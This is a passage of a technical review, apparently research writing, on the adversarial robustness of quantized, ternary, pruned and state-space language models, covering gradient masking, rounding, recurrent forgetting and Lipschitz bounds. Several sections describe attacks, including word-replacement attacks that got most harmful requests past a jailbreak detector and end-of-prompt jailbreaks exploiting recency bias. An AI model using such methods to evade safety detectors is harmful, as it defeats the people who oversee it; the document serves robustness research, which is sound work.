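Thermometer encoding, one of the defeated defenses, resembles low precision. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes in brightness usually leave the row unchanged, and the encoding has no useful gradient. The designers' own attack reduced accuracy only to 50%. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp in the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0% with the same limit on the size of the changes. When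 the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the classifier less robust.

Another defeated defense included rounding pixels to fewer bits, and the straight-through estimator was enough to bypass that step. An apparent robustness gain in a state space model also disappeared under a stronger attack.

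Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a model is masking its gradients. For example, an attack without the model's gradients may outperform one with full access, random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, or allowing larger changes may not make an attack more successful. Thermometer encoding showed the first sign when examples made on a different model reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, whereas the designers' direct attack had left it at 80%.

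AdvGLUE is a particularly poor test of the benefit that Fan and Tao propose, because it contains examples made on other models, and masking doesn't stop that kind of attack. If MatMul-Free LM did mask its gradient, its advantage over Transformer++ should be larger under a direct gradient attack and disappear under TextFooler. No published study appears to have run both attacks on a ternary language model.

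Athalye and colleagues also describe a form of masking that occurs when a network repeatedly feeds the output of each step into the next, which can make its gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. GLA and MatMul-Free LM feed outputs forward in this way at every token, but a very small gradient in these models can be accurate. If a gate has reduced an early word's effect on the memory to a thousandth of its original size, changing that word has little effect through that memory. Any resulting robustness would come from forgetting the word, not from masking the gradient.

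### Rounding can absorb a change or enlarge it

Low precision might also make a model more robust without hiding gradients. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to whole numbers. A change from 3.1 to 3.2 disappears, since both become 3. But a change from 3.45 to 3.55 becomes a change from 3 to 4, ten times as large. Rounding helps only if most changes remain small compared with the rounding step.

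Whether cheaper operations and low-precision weights hide the gradients depends on how much the model's layers enlarge or shrink a difference between two inputs. The largest factor by which a layer can enlarge a difference is its Lipschitz constant. If each of ten layers multiplies a difference of 0.1 by 1.5, it grows to about 5.8, far too large for rounding to remove. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.035.

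In *Defensive Quantization* (2019), Lin and colleagues found that quantization, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision, made an ordinary image classifier significantly less robust. They then added a training penalty to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below one. With this penalty, quantization improved robustness, especially at one-bit precision. Attacks with full access to the model and attacks without it gave consistent results, so masked gradients probably don't explain the improvement.

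Rounding the weights can cause a similar problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) describes how the rounded weights in each layer add an error, which later layers can enlarge until the classification is wrong.

Very coarse rounding of the input can sometimes help. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks that use lookup tables instead of weights and take thermometer-encoded images of handwritten digits as input. Encoding the images with finer levels sometimes made attacks substantially more successful, even when clean accuracy barely changed. This suggests that coarse levels had been rounding away some attacks, including ones that used no gradient. But rounding removes attacks only within certain regions and offers no general guarantee, since an attacker can look for an input close to a threshold.

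Rounding is less able to block attacks on text than attacks on images. An image attack may change each pixel by at most 8/256 of its range, and coarse rounding can remove a change that small. A word attack replaces an entire embedding. With 8-bit activations, the rounding step is less than 1% of the largest value, so even the embeddings of two near-synonyms will probably remain different after rounding.

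Designers of ternary models also tend to keep the embeddings at higher precision. In *TernaryLM* (2026), quantizing the embeddings did more damage than any other design change, raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) to 89.54. The speech recognition model in *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) keeps its embeddings and output layer at 6 bits because making them ternary degraded the model unacceptably. So the difference between an original word and its replacement usually enters a ternary model largely intact.

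### Quantized language models on altered text

Neshaei and colleagues report the largest benefit from low precision. They converted already trained BERT and DistilBERT classifiers to 8 bits and tested them on 1,000 examples per attack. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy on SST-2.

| Test | Original BERT | 8-bit BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 94.12 | 93.52 |
| TextFooler | 5.99 | 27.00 |
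| PSO | 6.96 | 16.04 |
| PWWS | 12.00 | 55.70 |

Adversarial accuracy rose by an average of 18.68 points across models, attacks and two datasets. Neshaei and colleagues suggest that lower precision makes the models less sensitive to changes in the input.

The 8-bit version may have scored higher because the adversarial examples were made for a slightly different model. Both versions were tested on the same examples, which were apparently made by attacking the original. If so, the original's low scores are unsurprising, because the attacker had kept changing each sentence until that model failed.

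These attacks stop searching when the label changes, so many examples are probably only just past the boundary between labels. If the original model gives an altered review a 51% chance of being negative, a small rounding error could lower this to 49% and restore the correct label. Any other small disturbance to the weights might do the same. An attacker who ran TextFooler on the 8-bit model would continue searching, and might succeed about as often as before.

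Some of the 8-bit model's gains may also be on sentences with no clear correct answer, because word substitutions can change what a sentence means. In one example, one of the attacks changed "a refreshingly novel ride" to "a refreshfully novel twit". An adversarial example must keep its original label for a human reader, and it isn't obvious that a person would still call this phrase positive. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng et al., 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks it analyzed changed the meaning.

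Quantization also helped in *GenoArmory* (2025), where TextFooler and a similar attack succeeded less often against 8-bit versions of DNA models. However, one quantization method, designed to remove unusually large values, left the models more vulnerable than the standard methods did. These results are only weak evidence about language, because DNA has no synonyms that a human reader could check.

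Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, ran a broader test on text. They gave programming problems to 12 models from four families, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, before and after quantization. They altered each problem in one of three ways: capitalizing up to five random letters, replacing random words with synonyms, or translating the problem into German and back. They then compared how much the success rates of the original and quantized models fell.

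Of the 126 comparisons in the results table, the quantized model lost less in 65 (51.59%), the original lost less in 54 (42.86%), and 7 were tied. (The paper's conclusion gives 59.72% for the quantized models, which doesn't match its results section.) If quantization had no effect and each untied comparison were an independent coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Several comparisons use the same problems with stricter tests, so they aren't independent, which makes the evidence that quantization helps even weaker.

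Fang and colleagues found that smaller models generally benefited more, while models above 7 billion parameters tended to be more robust in their original form. The pattern has exceptions, and some of the numbers are small. One test set has only 164 problems, so a fivefold difference in robustness can mean that one version lost five problems and the other lost one.

They also added random noise to the models' weights and found that quantized models usually tolerated more of it. Tolerating noisy weights is different from resisting altered text. They added the noise only to parameters that carry gradients, which quantized weights usually do not, so it may have missed much of each quantized model.

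These results come from altering the problems at random, without searching for wording that would defeat a given model, so they concern ordinary variation in phrasing more than deliberate attack. They suggest that quantization usually does little harm to this kind of robustness, but they don't show that it makes a model harder to attack.

### Pruned models

Ternary weights include zeros, which remove connections. Pruning does the same by setting some of a trained model's weights to zero, so evidence about pruning is relevant too. *Towards Robust Pruning* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested several pruning methods on BERT against the TextFooler attack. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 under attack, in percent, for different shares of weights removed.

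| Pruning method | Up to 30% | 50% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | 17.6 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| RobusT | 28.9 | 24.8 | 7.8 |
| Bag-of-Tricks | 25.7 | 21.6 | 17.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.3 | 43.1 | 37.6 |

With three of the four methods, removing more weights made the model less robust. If setting weights to zero helped by itself, the scores should have risen with the share of weights removed. When both removed 87.5% of the weights, the best method scored more than ten times as high as the worst.

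Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how much pre-trained knowledge survives pruning. A model that has learned that two words are near-synonyms represents them similarly, so swapping one for the other changes little. Careless pruning destroys some of this knowledge. Their method removes weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to keep each layer's output close to the unpruned model's.

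The best evidence that removing weights can help comes from comparing a pruned model with its unpruned original. Pruning half of the weights raised the model's score under attack from 30.4% to 43.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.3%. The gain is too large to dismiss, but knowledge retention can't fully explain it, since a pruned model can't retain more knowledge than the original had. The other methods show that setting more weights to zero doesn't automatically produce this gain.

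### Compressing a model and training one at low precision

All of these quantized and pruned language models began as trained full-precision models, whereas MatMul-Free LM was trained with ternary weights from the start. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes native low-bit training from converting existing models, and *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) calls the two settings fundamentally different.

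A compressed model approximates its original, so it probably shares most of the original's weaknesses, except on examples close to the boundary. A natively trained model learns its weights under the ternary constraint, so it may have quite different weaknesses, which could make it more or less robust. It also has no full-precision original to deviate from, so it avoids the weight errors that can accumulate across a compressed model's layers. Rounded activations can still enlarge a change in the input.

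So we can't infer from the 8-bit BERT results how robust MatMul-Free LM should be. Fan and Tao's comparison is the only direct evidence of its robustness, and it includes no full-precision model with the same gated recurrence. Training such a model on the same text and attacking it separately with HotFlip and TextFooler would show whether ternary weights affect robustness and whether the effect depends on the attacker's use of gradients.

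## Can a recurrent memory filter out or forget adversarial words?

Fan and Tao suggest that gating helps GLA filter out noisy input. A recurrent model might also forget an adversarial word that has already entered its hidden state, because each update shrinks what the state holds. Unlike forgetting, which affects every word alike, filtering works only if the model treats the adversarial word differently from the others. Fan and Tao did not test either idea.

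### What a gate can keep out

GLA's gate can't keep a new word out of memory. The model multiplies the old state by the gate and then adds the new token in full, whatever the gate's value. The model can still give an irrelevant token a small value vector, or a key that later queries don't match. Plain linear attention, which has no gate, can do that too, and softmax attention can give a token a weight close to zero.

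MatMul-Free LM can keep most of a new word's content out of its memory. It updates its state by h_t = f_t * h_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) * c_t, so a gate f_t close to one both protects the old state and blocks most of the new content. Suppose the state is 1 and an adversarial word has the content −1. With a gate of 0.95 the new state is 0.90, and with a gate of 0.5 it is 0. In Mamba, a small step size Δ_t similarly leaves the old state almost intact and admits little of the new token.

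MatMul-Free LM resisted sentence-level attacks less well than GLA, but it should have done better if gates that block words explained the results. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the two models also differ in other ways.

A filter also has to identify the adversarial word. In the general form of a state space model that Wang and colleagues give in their paper on these models' bottlenecks, the gate at each step depends only on the input at that step. In the first layer, that input is a single token, so the model sets the gate without any context. Higher layers receive vectors that already combine several tokens, so context can influence the gate, but the adversarial word may have altered those vectors too.

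A made-up web address is easy to recognize without context, while a near-synonym such as "decent" for "fine" looks like any other word. Even a perfect filter can undo only attacks that add text. Blocking an appended address restores the original review, but blocking "bybble", a misspelling of "bubble", leaves the review with a word missing. The rest of the sentence may be enough to classify it correctly, unless the missing word carried the opinion.

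### How a contracting memory forgets

Suppose the hidden state is a single number with a fixed gate a, between 0 and 1:

h_t = a h_(t-1) + b u_t

Here u_t is the input and b sets how strongly it affects the state. If the recurrence runs twice on the same text, except that one input differs by δ, the two states differ by bδ right after that token. All later inputs are the same, so each later update multiplies the difference by a, and after n more tokens it is a^n bδ.

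With a = 0.9, a disturbance at the last token keeps its full effect, one 10 tokens earlier keeps 35%, and one 50 tokens earlier keeps only 0.5%. These percentages are the same for any word and any size of δ, so in this simple case forgetting reduces large changes by the same proportion as small ones.

A recurrent memory has little time to forget in a short text. GLA is biased towards remembering, and with a gate of about 0.96, a disturbance would still keep more than 40% of its effect after 20 tokens, which is often about the length of an SST-2 review. Forgetting therefore probably contributed little to GLA's results in Fan and Tao's comparison, at least on that task.

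An attacker may also disturb every token. If each input can shift by up to δ, the effects add up to bδ(1 + a + a² + ...), which never exceeds

bδ / (1 − a).

With b = 1 and δ = 0.1, this limit rises from 0.2 at a = 0.5 to 1 at a = 0.9 and 10 at a = 0.99, so a longer memory gives a weaker guarantee.

These numbers make the short memory look more resistant than it is, because it also accumulates less of the useful signal. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the state can reach 2 at a = 0.5, 10 at a = 0.9 and 100 at a = 0.99. The worst disturbance is 10% of the maximum in all three cases. MatMul-Free LM's update includes this scaling because its b is 1 − f. With a constant gate, the limit for that model is δ, however long the memory.

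Fast forgetting is a disadvantage against an attacker who can change only a few words. The last token carries 1 − a of the total weight, which is 50% at a = 0.5 but only 1% at a = 0.99. In a text of 100 tokens with a = 0.9, an attacker allowed to change 15% of them, the limit in AdvGLUE, could change the last 15, which carry 79% of the weight. If the model averaged its inputs equally, any 15 tokens would carry 15%.

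Real models also stack many layers, which slows the forgetting. Suppose a second layer with the same gate reads the first layer's state:

y_t = a y_(t-1) + h_t

A disturbance can now stay in the first layer's memory for some of the intervening tokens and in the second's for the rest. There are n + 1 ways to divide n tokens between the layers, so (with b = 1) the effect after n tokens is (n + 1) a^n times the original disturbance. With a = 0.9, the effect grows to 3.8 times the original after 10 tokens, even though each layer contracts. After 50 tokens, 26% remains, compared with 0.5% for a single layer. Wang and colleagues observed a benefit of this longer memory when they trained Mamba models of different depths on long texts. Deeper models generally made better use of the long context, although the gains leveled off and then reversed beyond a certain depth.

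An experiment could distinguish filtering from forgetting by inserting the same irrelevant web address at the start, middle and end of long reviews. A model that filters should resist the address in every position, while one that only forgets should resist it at the start and be most vulnerable at the end.

### A stability theorem for Mamba

Mamba's gates change with every token, so a single number *a* doesn't describe them. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) asked whether such a model can still keep small rounding errors under control. Training with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers saves time and memory, but Mamba's official guidance cautioned against it because a recurrence might compound these errors from one token to the next.

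They used the maximal Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how quickly two almost identical states move apart:

λ = lim (1/T) log ‖∂h_T/∂h_(T-1) · ... · ∂h_1/∂h_0‖, as T goes to infinity.

Each derivative measures how much a small difference in one state changes the next, and their product gives the effect over the whole text. If λ is positive, differences grow exponentially, and if it is negative, they shrink. In the scalar example every derivative is a, so with a = 0.9 the exponent is log 0.9, or about −0.105.

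In Mamba, each derivative is the diagonal matrix exp(Δ_t A). The entries of A are never positive and those of Δ_t are never negative, so every entry of the product is at most one and λ can't be positive. From this Halloran and colleagues derive their theorem. If the state and the input at some token change by a small ε, then after N further tokens the deviation is of the order of

ε exp(Nζ), for some ζ ≤ 0.

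A second theorem extends the result from the hidden state to the layer's output.

The condition allows ζ = 0, in which case a disturbance may never fade. In the scalar model, this corresponds to a = 1. Mamba can approach this case with a very small Δ_t at the tokens that follow the disturbance, which is also how it preserves useful information. The theorem therefore rules out exponential growth but doesn't guarantee that the model forgets.

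There is also a gap in how the proof treats the gates. The derivative with respect to the previous state is correct, because Mamba computes each gate from the current token and not from the state. But the theorem also changes the current input, and in Mamba a different input produces a different gate. The proof uses the same gates for the original and the altered text. Suppose the altered word turns the gate a into a′ and the new content bu into b′u′. The state then changes by

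(a′ − a) h_(t-1) + (b′u′ − bu).

The proof leaves out the first term, which grows with the amount already in memory. An attacker's word can therefore do damage by erasing what came before it. For example, if the memory holds 5 and the gate is 0.95 for the original word but 0.5 for its replacement, the replacement leaves the state 2.25 lower than the original would, even when both words add the same content.

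Within one layer, the gates at later tokens depend on words that the attacker hasn't changed, so they still shrink this jump. In a full model, the higher layers compute their gates from the outputs of the lower ones, so one altered word can change the gates at every later token. Halloran and colleagues' theorem covers a single Mamba block, so it doesn't address this effect.

Even without that gap, the theorem would have little bearing on replaced words. A Lyapunov exponent describes changes so small that the model responds to them almost linearly. Rounding to 16 bits usually produces changes that small, but replacing a word replaces its whole embedding. A change can also do harm without growing. If a review scores 0.3 above the boundary between negative and positive, and a new word lowers the score by 0.5, the label changes immediately.

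In the experiments that accompany the theorem, Halloran and colleagues tested the effect of rounding. They measured how much accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, changed when they switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, in two 16-bit formats called FP16 and BF16. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

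| Setting | Mamba, FP16 | Pythia, FP16 | Mamba, BF16 | Pythia, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained models | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

In Halloran and colleagues' tests of training precision, Mamba tolerated rounding errors about as well as the transformers, and somewhat better after fine-tuning. But rounding errors, unlike adversarial words, aren't chosen to cause a mistake, and the researchers mention adversarial robustness only as a possible extension of their work.

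### Certifying a classifier that contracts

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter a model's answer. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, derives such certificates for a small recurrent classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. The classifier's state has eight numbers and is updated by h_t = A h_(t-1) + B u_t, the matrix version of the scalar example, with the same matrix A at every token.

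The certificate covers attacks that shift every coordinate of every word's embedding by up to δ. Interval bound propagation tracks, token by token, the lowest and highest values that each number in the state could reach. After the last token, this gives a range of possible scores. The comment is certified if the whole range lies on the correct side of the decision boundary.

How wide the range becomes depends on A. Thapliyal adds up the absolute values in each row of A and calls the largest sum ‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is below one, which Thapliyal calls the contraction condition, the half-width of the intervals for the state never exceeds

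δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖),

where ‖B‖ is the corresponding sum for B. This has the same form as bδ/(1 − a). Thapliyal trained one classifier with a penalty whenever ‖A‖ rose above one, and another without it. The norm ended at 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that the method could certify.

| δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
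| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty clearly helped without reducing accuracy. (One passage of the paper gives 68% instead of 59% for the smallest δ, but the abstract and the table both give 59%.) However, forgetting may explain little of the improvement. Over the 64 tokens that the classifier reads, a disturbance could in the worst case keep 94% of its size with a norm of 0.999 and grow about 260-fold with a norm of 1.091. The penalty therefore mainly guarantees that disturbances don't grow, which matters less in short texts. When Thapliyal cut the comments to four tokens, the method certified 99.6% of them with the penalty and 99.2% without.

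These certificates cover only very small changes. Thapliyal measured the distances between the classifier's word embeddings and found that a δ of 0.0001 is well below the distance between a typical word and its misspelling. A δ of 0.001 reaches only the closest pairs of synonyms. The comparison is rough, because the certificate allows all the words to move at once while a typo moves one. Larger certificates would require more confident scores, but contraction only narrows the range of possible scores without moving the score away from the boundary. Correctly classified toxic comments lie on average only 0.14 from the boundary, and at δ = 0.001 the half-width of the range is already 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments.

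The contraction condition, ‖A‖ below one, is enough to keep the intervals bounded, but it isn't necessary in general. Thapliyal presents it as necessary too, and claims that the intervals grow without limit whenever ‖A‖ is one or more. The two stacked layers with a = 0.9 are a counterexample. Written as a single system, they have a matrix with rows (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), so ‖A‖ is 1.8. Yet if every input can shift by 0.1, the half-widths settle at 1 for the first layer and 10 for the second. The condition is necessary when A is diagonal, because the norm is then the largest entry.

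The intervals can also be wider than the disturbances they are meant to contain, although Thapliyal describes them as exact. Following each number separately misses effects that cancel. For example, applying the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) twice multiplies any state by exactly 0.5, so every disturbance fades quickly. But the matrix's norm is one, and the calculated intervals widen forever. A comment that the method can't certify may therefore still be safe.

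A more serious limit is that the classifier is linear and has no gates that respond to the text, so its A stays the same whatever the attacker writes. Thapliyal notes that the certificates don't apply to models with nonlinear gating, selection or attention, which excludes GLA, MatMul-Free LM and Mamba.

### The jailbreak detector

Thapliyal then trained a larger recurrent classifier, again with a contraction penalty, to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce harmful content. The classifier takes the word embeddings of a small Mamba model as input. Thapliyal compared it with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, applied to the average of the same embeddings. The table shows how often each classifier scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one on three benchmarks.

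| Benchmark | Recurrent detector | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.3% | 100% |
| AdvBench | 98.1% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 94.7% | 100% |

So the recurrence wasn't needed for detection. Thapliyal argues that the recurrence has the advantage of being certifiable, unlike the linear classifier, but a linear classifier on averaged embeddings is easy to certify. If every coordinate of every embedding shifts by at most δ, the average shifts by at most δ, so the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, for a text of any length. The average keeps every word, but it limits the damage from any single word in a text of T words by giving each word only 1/T of the weight.

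Attacks on the recurrent detector show that a model can resist small shifts in its embeddings without resisting word replacements. One attack used gradients to move the embeddings slightly, within a fixed total distance. After 100 steps, the average score had fallen from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every prompt. Thapliyal then replaced whole words in 30 harmful requests, over at most ten steps. An attack using only the detector's scores got 93.3% of the requests past it, and a HotFlip-style attack using gradients got all of them through.

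Neither word attack worked on requests wrapped in a role-play story or another long template. Thapliyal attributes this to the template spreading the evidence of harm over many positions, so replacing a few words isn't enough. The detector averages its outputs over all tokens before deciding, which would help for the same reason. If this is right, these prompts resisted attack because the detector kept information from many places.

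### Forgetting removes useful text too

Wang and colleagues study the same decay as a weakness. For a single SSM layer with output y_t and input x_s at an earlier token, their Theorem 3.1 shows that

|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ C exp(−κ(t − s)), with κ = log(1/A_max),

where A_max is the largest gate value and C is a constant. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the layer's functions are smooth and that every gate value lies strictly between 0 and 1. The influence of a token therefore falls at least exponentially with distance. In the scalar case with a = 0.9, κ is 0.105.

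Unlike Halloran and colleagues, they account for a word's effect on its own gate. Their proof separates what the word adds to the state from how its gate changes what was already stored, and shows that later gates shrink both effects. Because the bound holds at every permitted input, it also limits the effect of large changes. Adding up the small effects along a straight line from one embedding to another shows that replacing a word changes the output by at most C exp(−κ(t − s)) times the distance between the two embeddings.

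So a single layer eventually forgets a replaced word. But C may be large, and forgetting is slow if A_max is close to one. When A_max is 0.999, the bound takes about 700 tokens to fall by half. The bound also gives no protection against replaced words near the end of the text.

The theorem applies to important words as well as adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues found that in trained Mamba models of several sizes, a token's influence did fall roughly exponentially with distance. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the text had more influence than those in the middle.

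They also tested whether this affects what a model can retrieve. They hid a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and then asked about it, so a model could give the expected answer only by using the document. Mistral-7B, a transformer, performed about equally well wherever the statement was. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end and worse when it was near the beginning.

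The test counts repeating the false statement as a success. If an attacker had planted the same sentence, repeating it would be a failure, and Mamba's poor recall of the early part of the document would look like robustness. But a model that forgets text because of its position loses evidence on page one as well as attacks.

Wang and colleagues propose a partial remedy called polarization. In each Mamba layer, they fix one gate value at one, so that part of the state never forgets, and another at zero, so that part of it holds only the current token. They tested this on a task in which the model reads pairs of keys and values and must recall the value for a given key. With 256 pairs, a standard four-layer model recalled 33.5% correctly and the polarized version 81.6%. But the part of the state that never forgets corresponds to a = 1 in the scalar example. It no longer contracts, so the guarantee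 is lost and disturbances at every token can accumulate without limit.

### Noise at the beginning and end of an image

Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test how recency affects robustness. They fed each image to the model as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, followed by a special token from which the model predicted the class. They then replaced one row of 32 pixels with random noise. They tested a transformer and three recurrent models, Mamba, RWKV and H3. The table gives accuracy in percent.

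| Model | No noise | First row | Middle row | Last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 51.5 | 12.6 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 15.0 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 56.9 |

Noise in the last row lowered Mamba's accuracy by 81% of its original value, almost to the 10% expected from guessing, while the transformer's fell by 8%. Noise in the first row lowered Mamba's accuracy by only 2% and the transformer's by 23%. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on where the noise is, and an attacker who can choose the position would do far more damage to Mamba.

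Distance only partly protected Mamba. Noise in the middle row reduced its accuracy by 24%, even though 480 more pixels follow that row. The noise probably caused some of that loss by hiding the object in the photograph, since the transformer also lost 14%.

H3's results show that recurrent models needn't be this fragile. Like Mamba and RWKV, H3 lost more from noise in the last row than from noise in the first, but its largest loss in the table was 13%, compared with 23% for the transformer. Theorem 3.1 predicts that influence declines with distance, but it doesn't predict how much damage noise at the end will do, which also depends on what else the model has learned to use.

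In a second test, Wang and colleagues replaced the end of each sequence with pixels from an image of another class, such as a horse. The recurrent models then predicted "horse" much more often than when the same number of pixels was replaced at the beginning. Position made little difference for the transformer. However, the attack usually had to replace at least a quarter of the image to succeed, and the correct label for an image altered that much is less clear.

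These experiments are only indirect evidence about language. The models had three small layers and were trained without noise, and the noise in the tests was random rather than optimized as an attack. The most important design choice was to put the class token at the end, immediately after the disturbed pixels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over the sequence or placing the class token in the middle is generally more robust, but they wanted a setup that would reveal the bias. A language model that writes text can't use either alternative, because it predicts each new token from the end of the text so far.

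They conclude that SSM-based language models are particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks, because an operator's instructions usually come first, in a system prompt, and an attacker can place conflicting instructions at the end. The conclusion is plausible, but they didn't test it on a language model. They also suggest that fine-tuning may not help, because the recency bias remains whatever the weights are. However, the strength of the bias depends on A_max, which does depend on the weights, and they note that Mamba's input-dependent gates can bring A_max closer to one. A model with gates near one could retain its system prompt over a long conversation, but the attacker's words would still help set those gates, and hidden state poisoning exploits this.

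## Is a simpler model harder to disturb because it computes a smoother function?

Fan and Tao suggest that the complexity of Transformer++ could make it sensitive to small perturbations. One possible reason is that an expressive model can fit chance patterns in its training data. For instance, if the word "lunch" happened to appear mostly in negative reviews, the model might learn to treat it as evidence that a review is negative. A less expressive model should compute a smoother function, whose output changes less when someone swaps a word.

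If a simpler model is harder to disturb because it computes a smoother function, the protection wouldn't depend on how the attacker chooses words or where those words appear in the text. But Fan and Tao did not measure how smooth any of their three models was.

### Measuring smoothness

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K |x − x′|

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Compare two simple functions:

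- 3x changes by 0.3 when x goes from 1 to 1.1, and by 0.3 when x goes from 100 to 100.1.
- x² changes by 0.21 in the first case and by 20.01 in the second.

The first function has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The second, x², has none, because it gets steeper without limit as x grows. Between −1 and 1, however, x² never changes more than twice as fast as x, so its Lipschitz constant there is 2. Mathematicians call such a function locally but not globally Lipschitz.

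A small Lipschitz constant K protects a prediction only if the model's score is also far enough from the decision threshold. Suppose a model calls a review positive when its score is above zero, and this review scores 0.6. With K = 2, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can alter the label. Halving all the model's scores would reduce K to 1, but it would also reduce this review's score to 0.3, and the same attacks would succeed. So one model can have a lower Lipschitz constant than another without being any more robust.

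### Softmax attention can be arbitrarily steep

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard softmax attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their proof starts with tokens that are single numbers. For three tokens x, −s and s, with all learned weights equal to one, the scores for the first token are x², −xs and xs. At x = 0 all three scores are zero, so softmax weights the tokens equally and the output is their average, 0.

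Moving x away from zero shifts the attention weights. At x = 0, the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, or 2s²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 when s = 1 and 67 when s = 10. When the other two tokens are far apart, a slight change in the query shifts the attention from an even split to just one of them. The rate has no upper limit because s can be arbitrarily large.

In practice, s can't be arbitrarily large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, and other work give bounds for softmax attention when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is a mild restriction, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. However, the 2026 review notes that the bound grows with input size and text length, so it may be too loose to certify anything useful about a long document.

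An attacker who can write vectors directly into a model, instead of choosing words, isn't confined to the usual range of embeddings. The OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) optimized such vectors by gradient descent. The vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and a handful of them made the attack succeed almost every time. This suggests that a guarantee for ordinary word embeddings would not cover this kind of attack, though it doesn't prove that steep attention was the reason the attack succeeded.

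### Removing the softmax does not remove the problem

Linear attention still multiplies queries, keys and values, and all three come from the same tokens. Doubling every token therefore multiplies the output by eight. A function with a global Lipschitz constant can't grow that fast, so linear attention doesn't have one either.

With the same three tokens, plain linear attention outputs x(x² + 2s²). The table shows how much each output changes when x rises from 0 to 0.1.

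| Other tokens | Softmax attention | Plain linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| −10 and 10 | 5.8 | 20 |
| −100 and 100 | 100 | 2,000 |

In every row, the output of linear attention moves further than that of softmax attention. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the values, so its output stays within their range, though it can change abruptly within that range. Plain linear attention weights the values by query-key products without dividing by the total weight, so its output has no such limit. Katharopoulos and colleagues' version does divide, which keeps the output within the range of the values, but the output can still change more steeply as the values get larger.

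The other operations in efficient models don't supply a global constant either. GLA adds another product by multiplying the stored memory by a gate that depends on the current token. MatMul-Free LM updates its state to a weighted average of the old state and the new content, so the result stays between them. But the current token sets the weights, and a small change in a weight has a larger effect when the state and the content are far apart.

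These examples leave out much of a real model. Transformers and their efficient competitors rescale the vectors between layers, which limits how large the numbers can get, and how steep a model's function becomes, within the range its architecture allows, depends on training. The table therefore shows that one can't infer that GLA is smoother than Transformer++ from its lack of a softmax, but it isn't evidence that GLA is less smooth.

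Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that does have a global Lipschitz constant and keeps the softmax. They replaced the dot product of query and key with the negative squared distance between them, and used the same matrix to compute both. If a token moves far away from the others, its weight falls quickly enough to offset its size. The limit on the layer's steepness still grows with text length, but only roughly logarithmically if a change is measured by its largest entry. The layer is smoother than standard attention but requires no less computation, because it still compares every pair of tokens.

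### A theorem in the opposite direction

A model with too few parameters may have to be steep to fit its data. The wave sin(ωx) has one adjustable number, ω. A large enough ω can usually put the wave above zero at some chosen points and below zero at others. But its slope then reaches ω, so a tiny step from one of those points can change the sign. A function with more parameters could fit the same points with gentler slopes.

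Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each described by d numbers. The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor would have an average squared error of σ². If the model's error on its training examples is lower than σ² by some amount ε, it has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least

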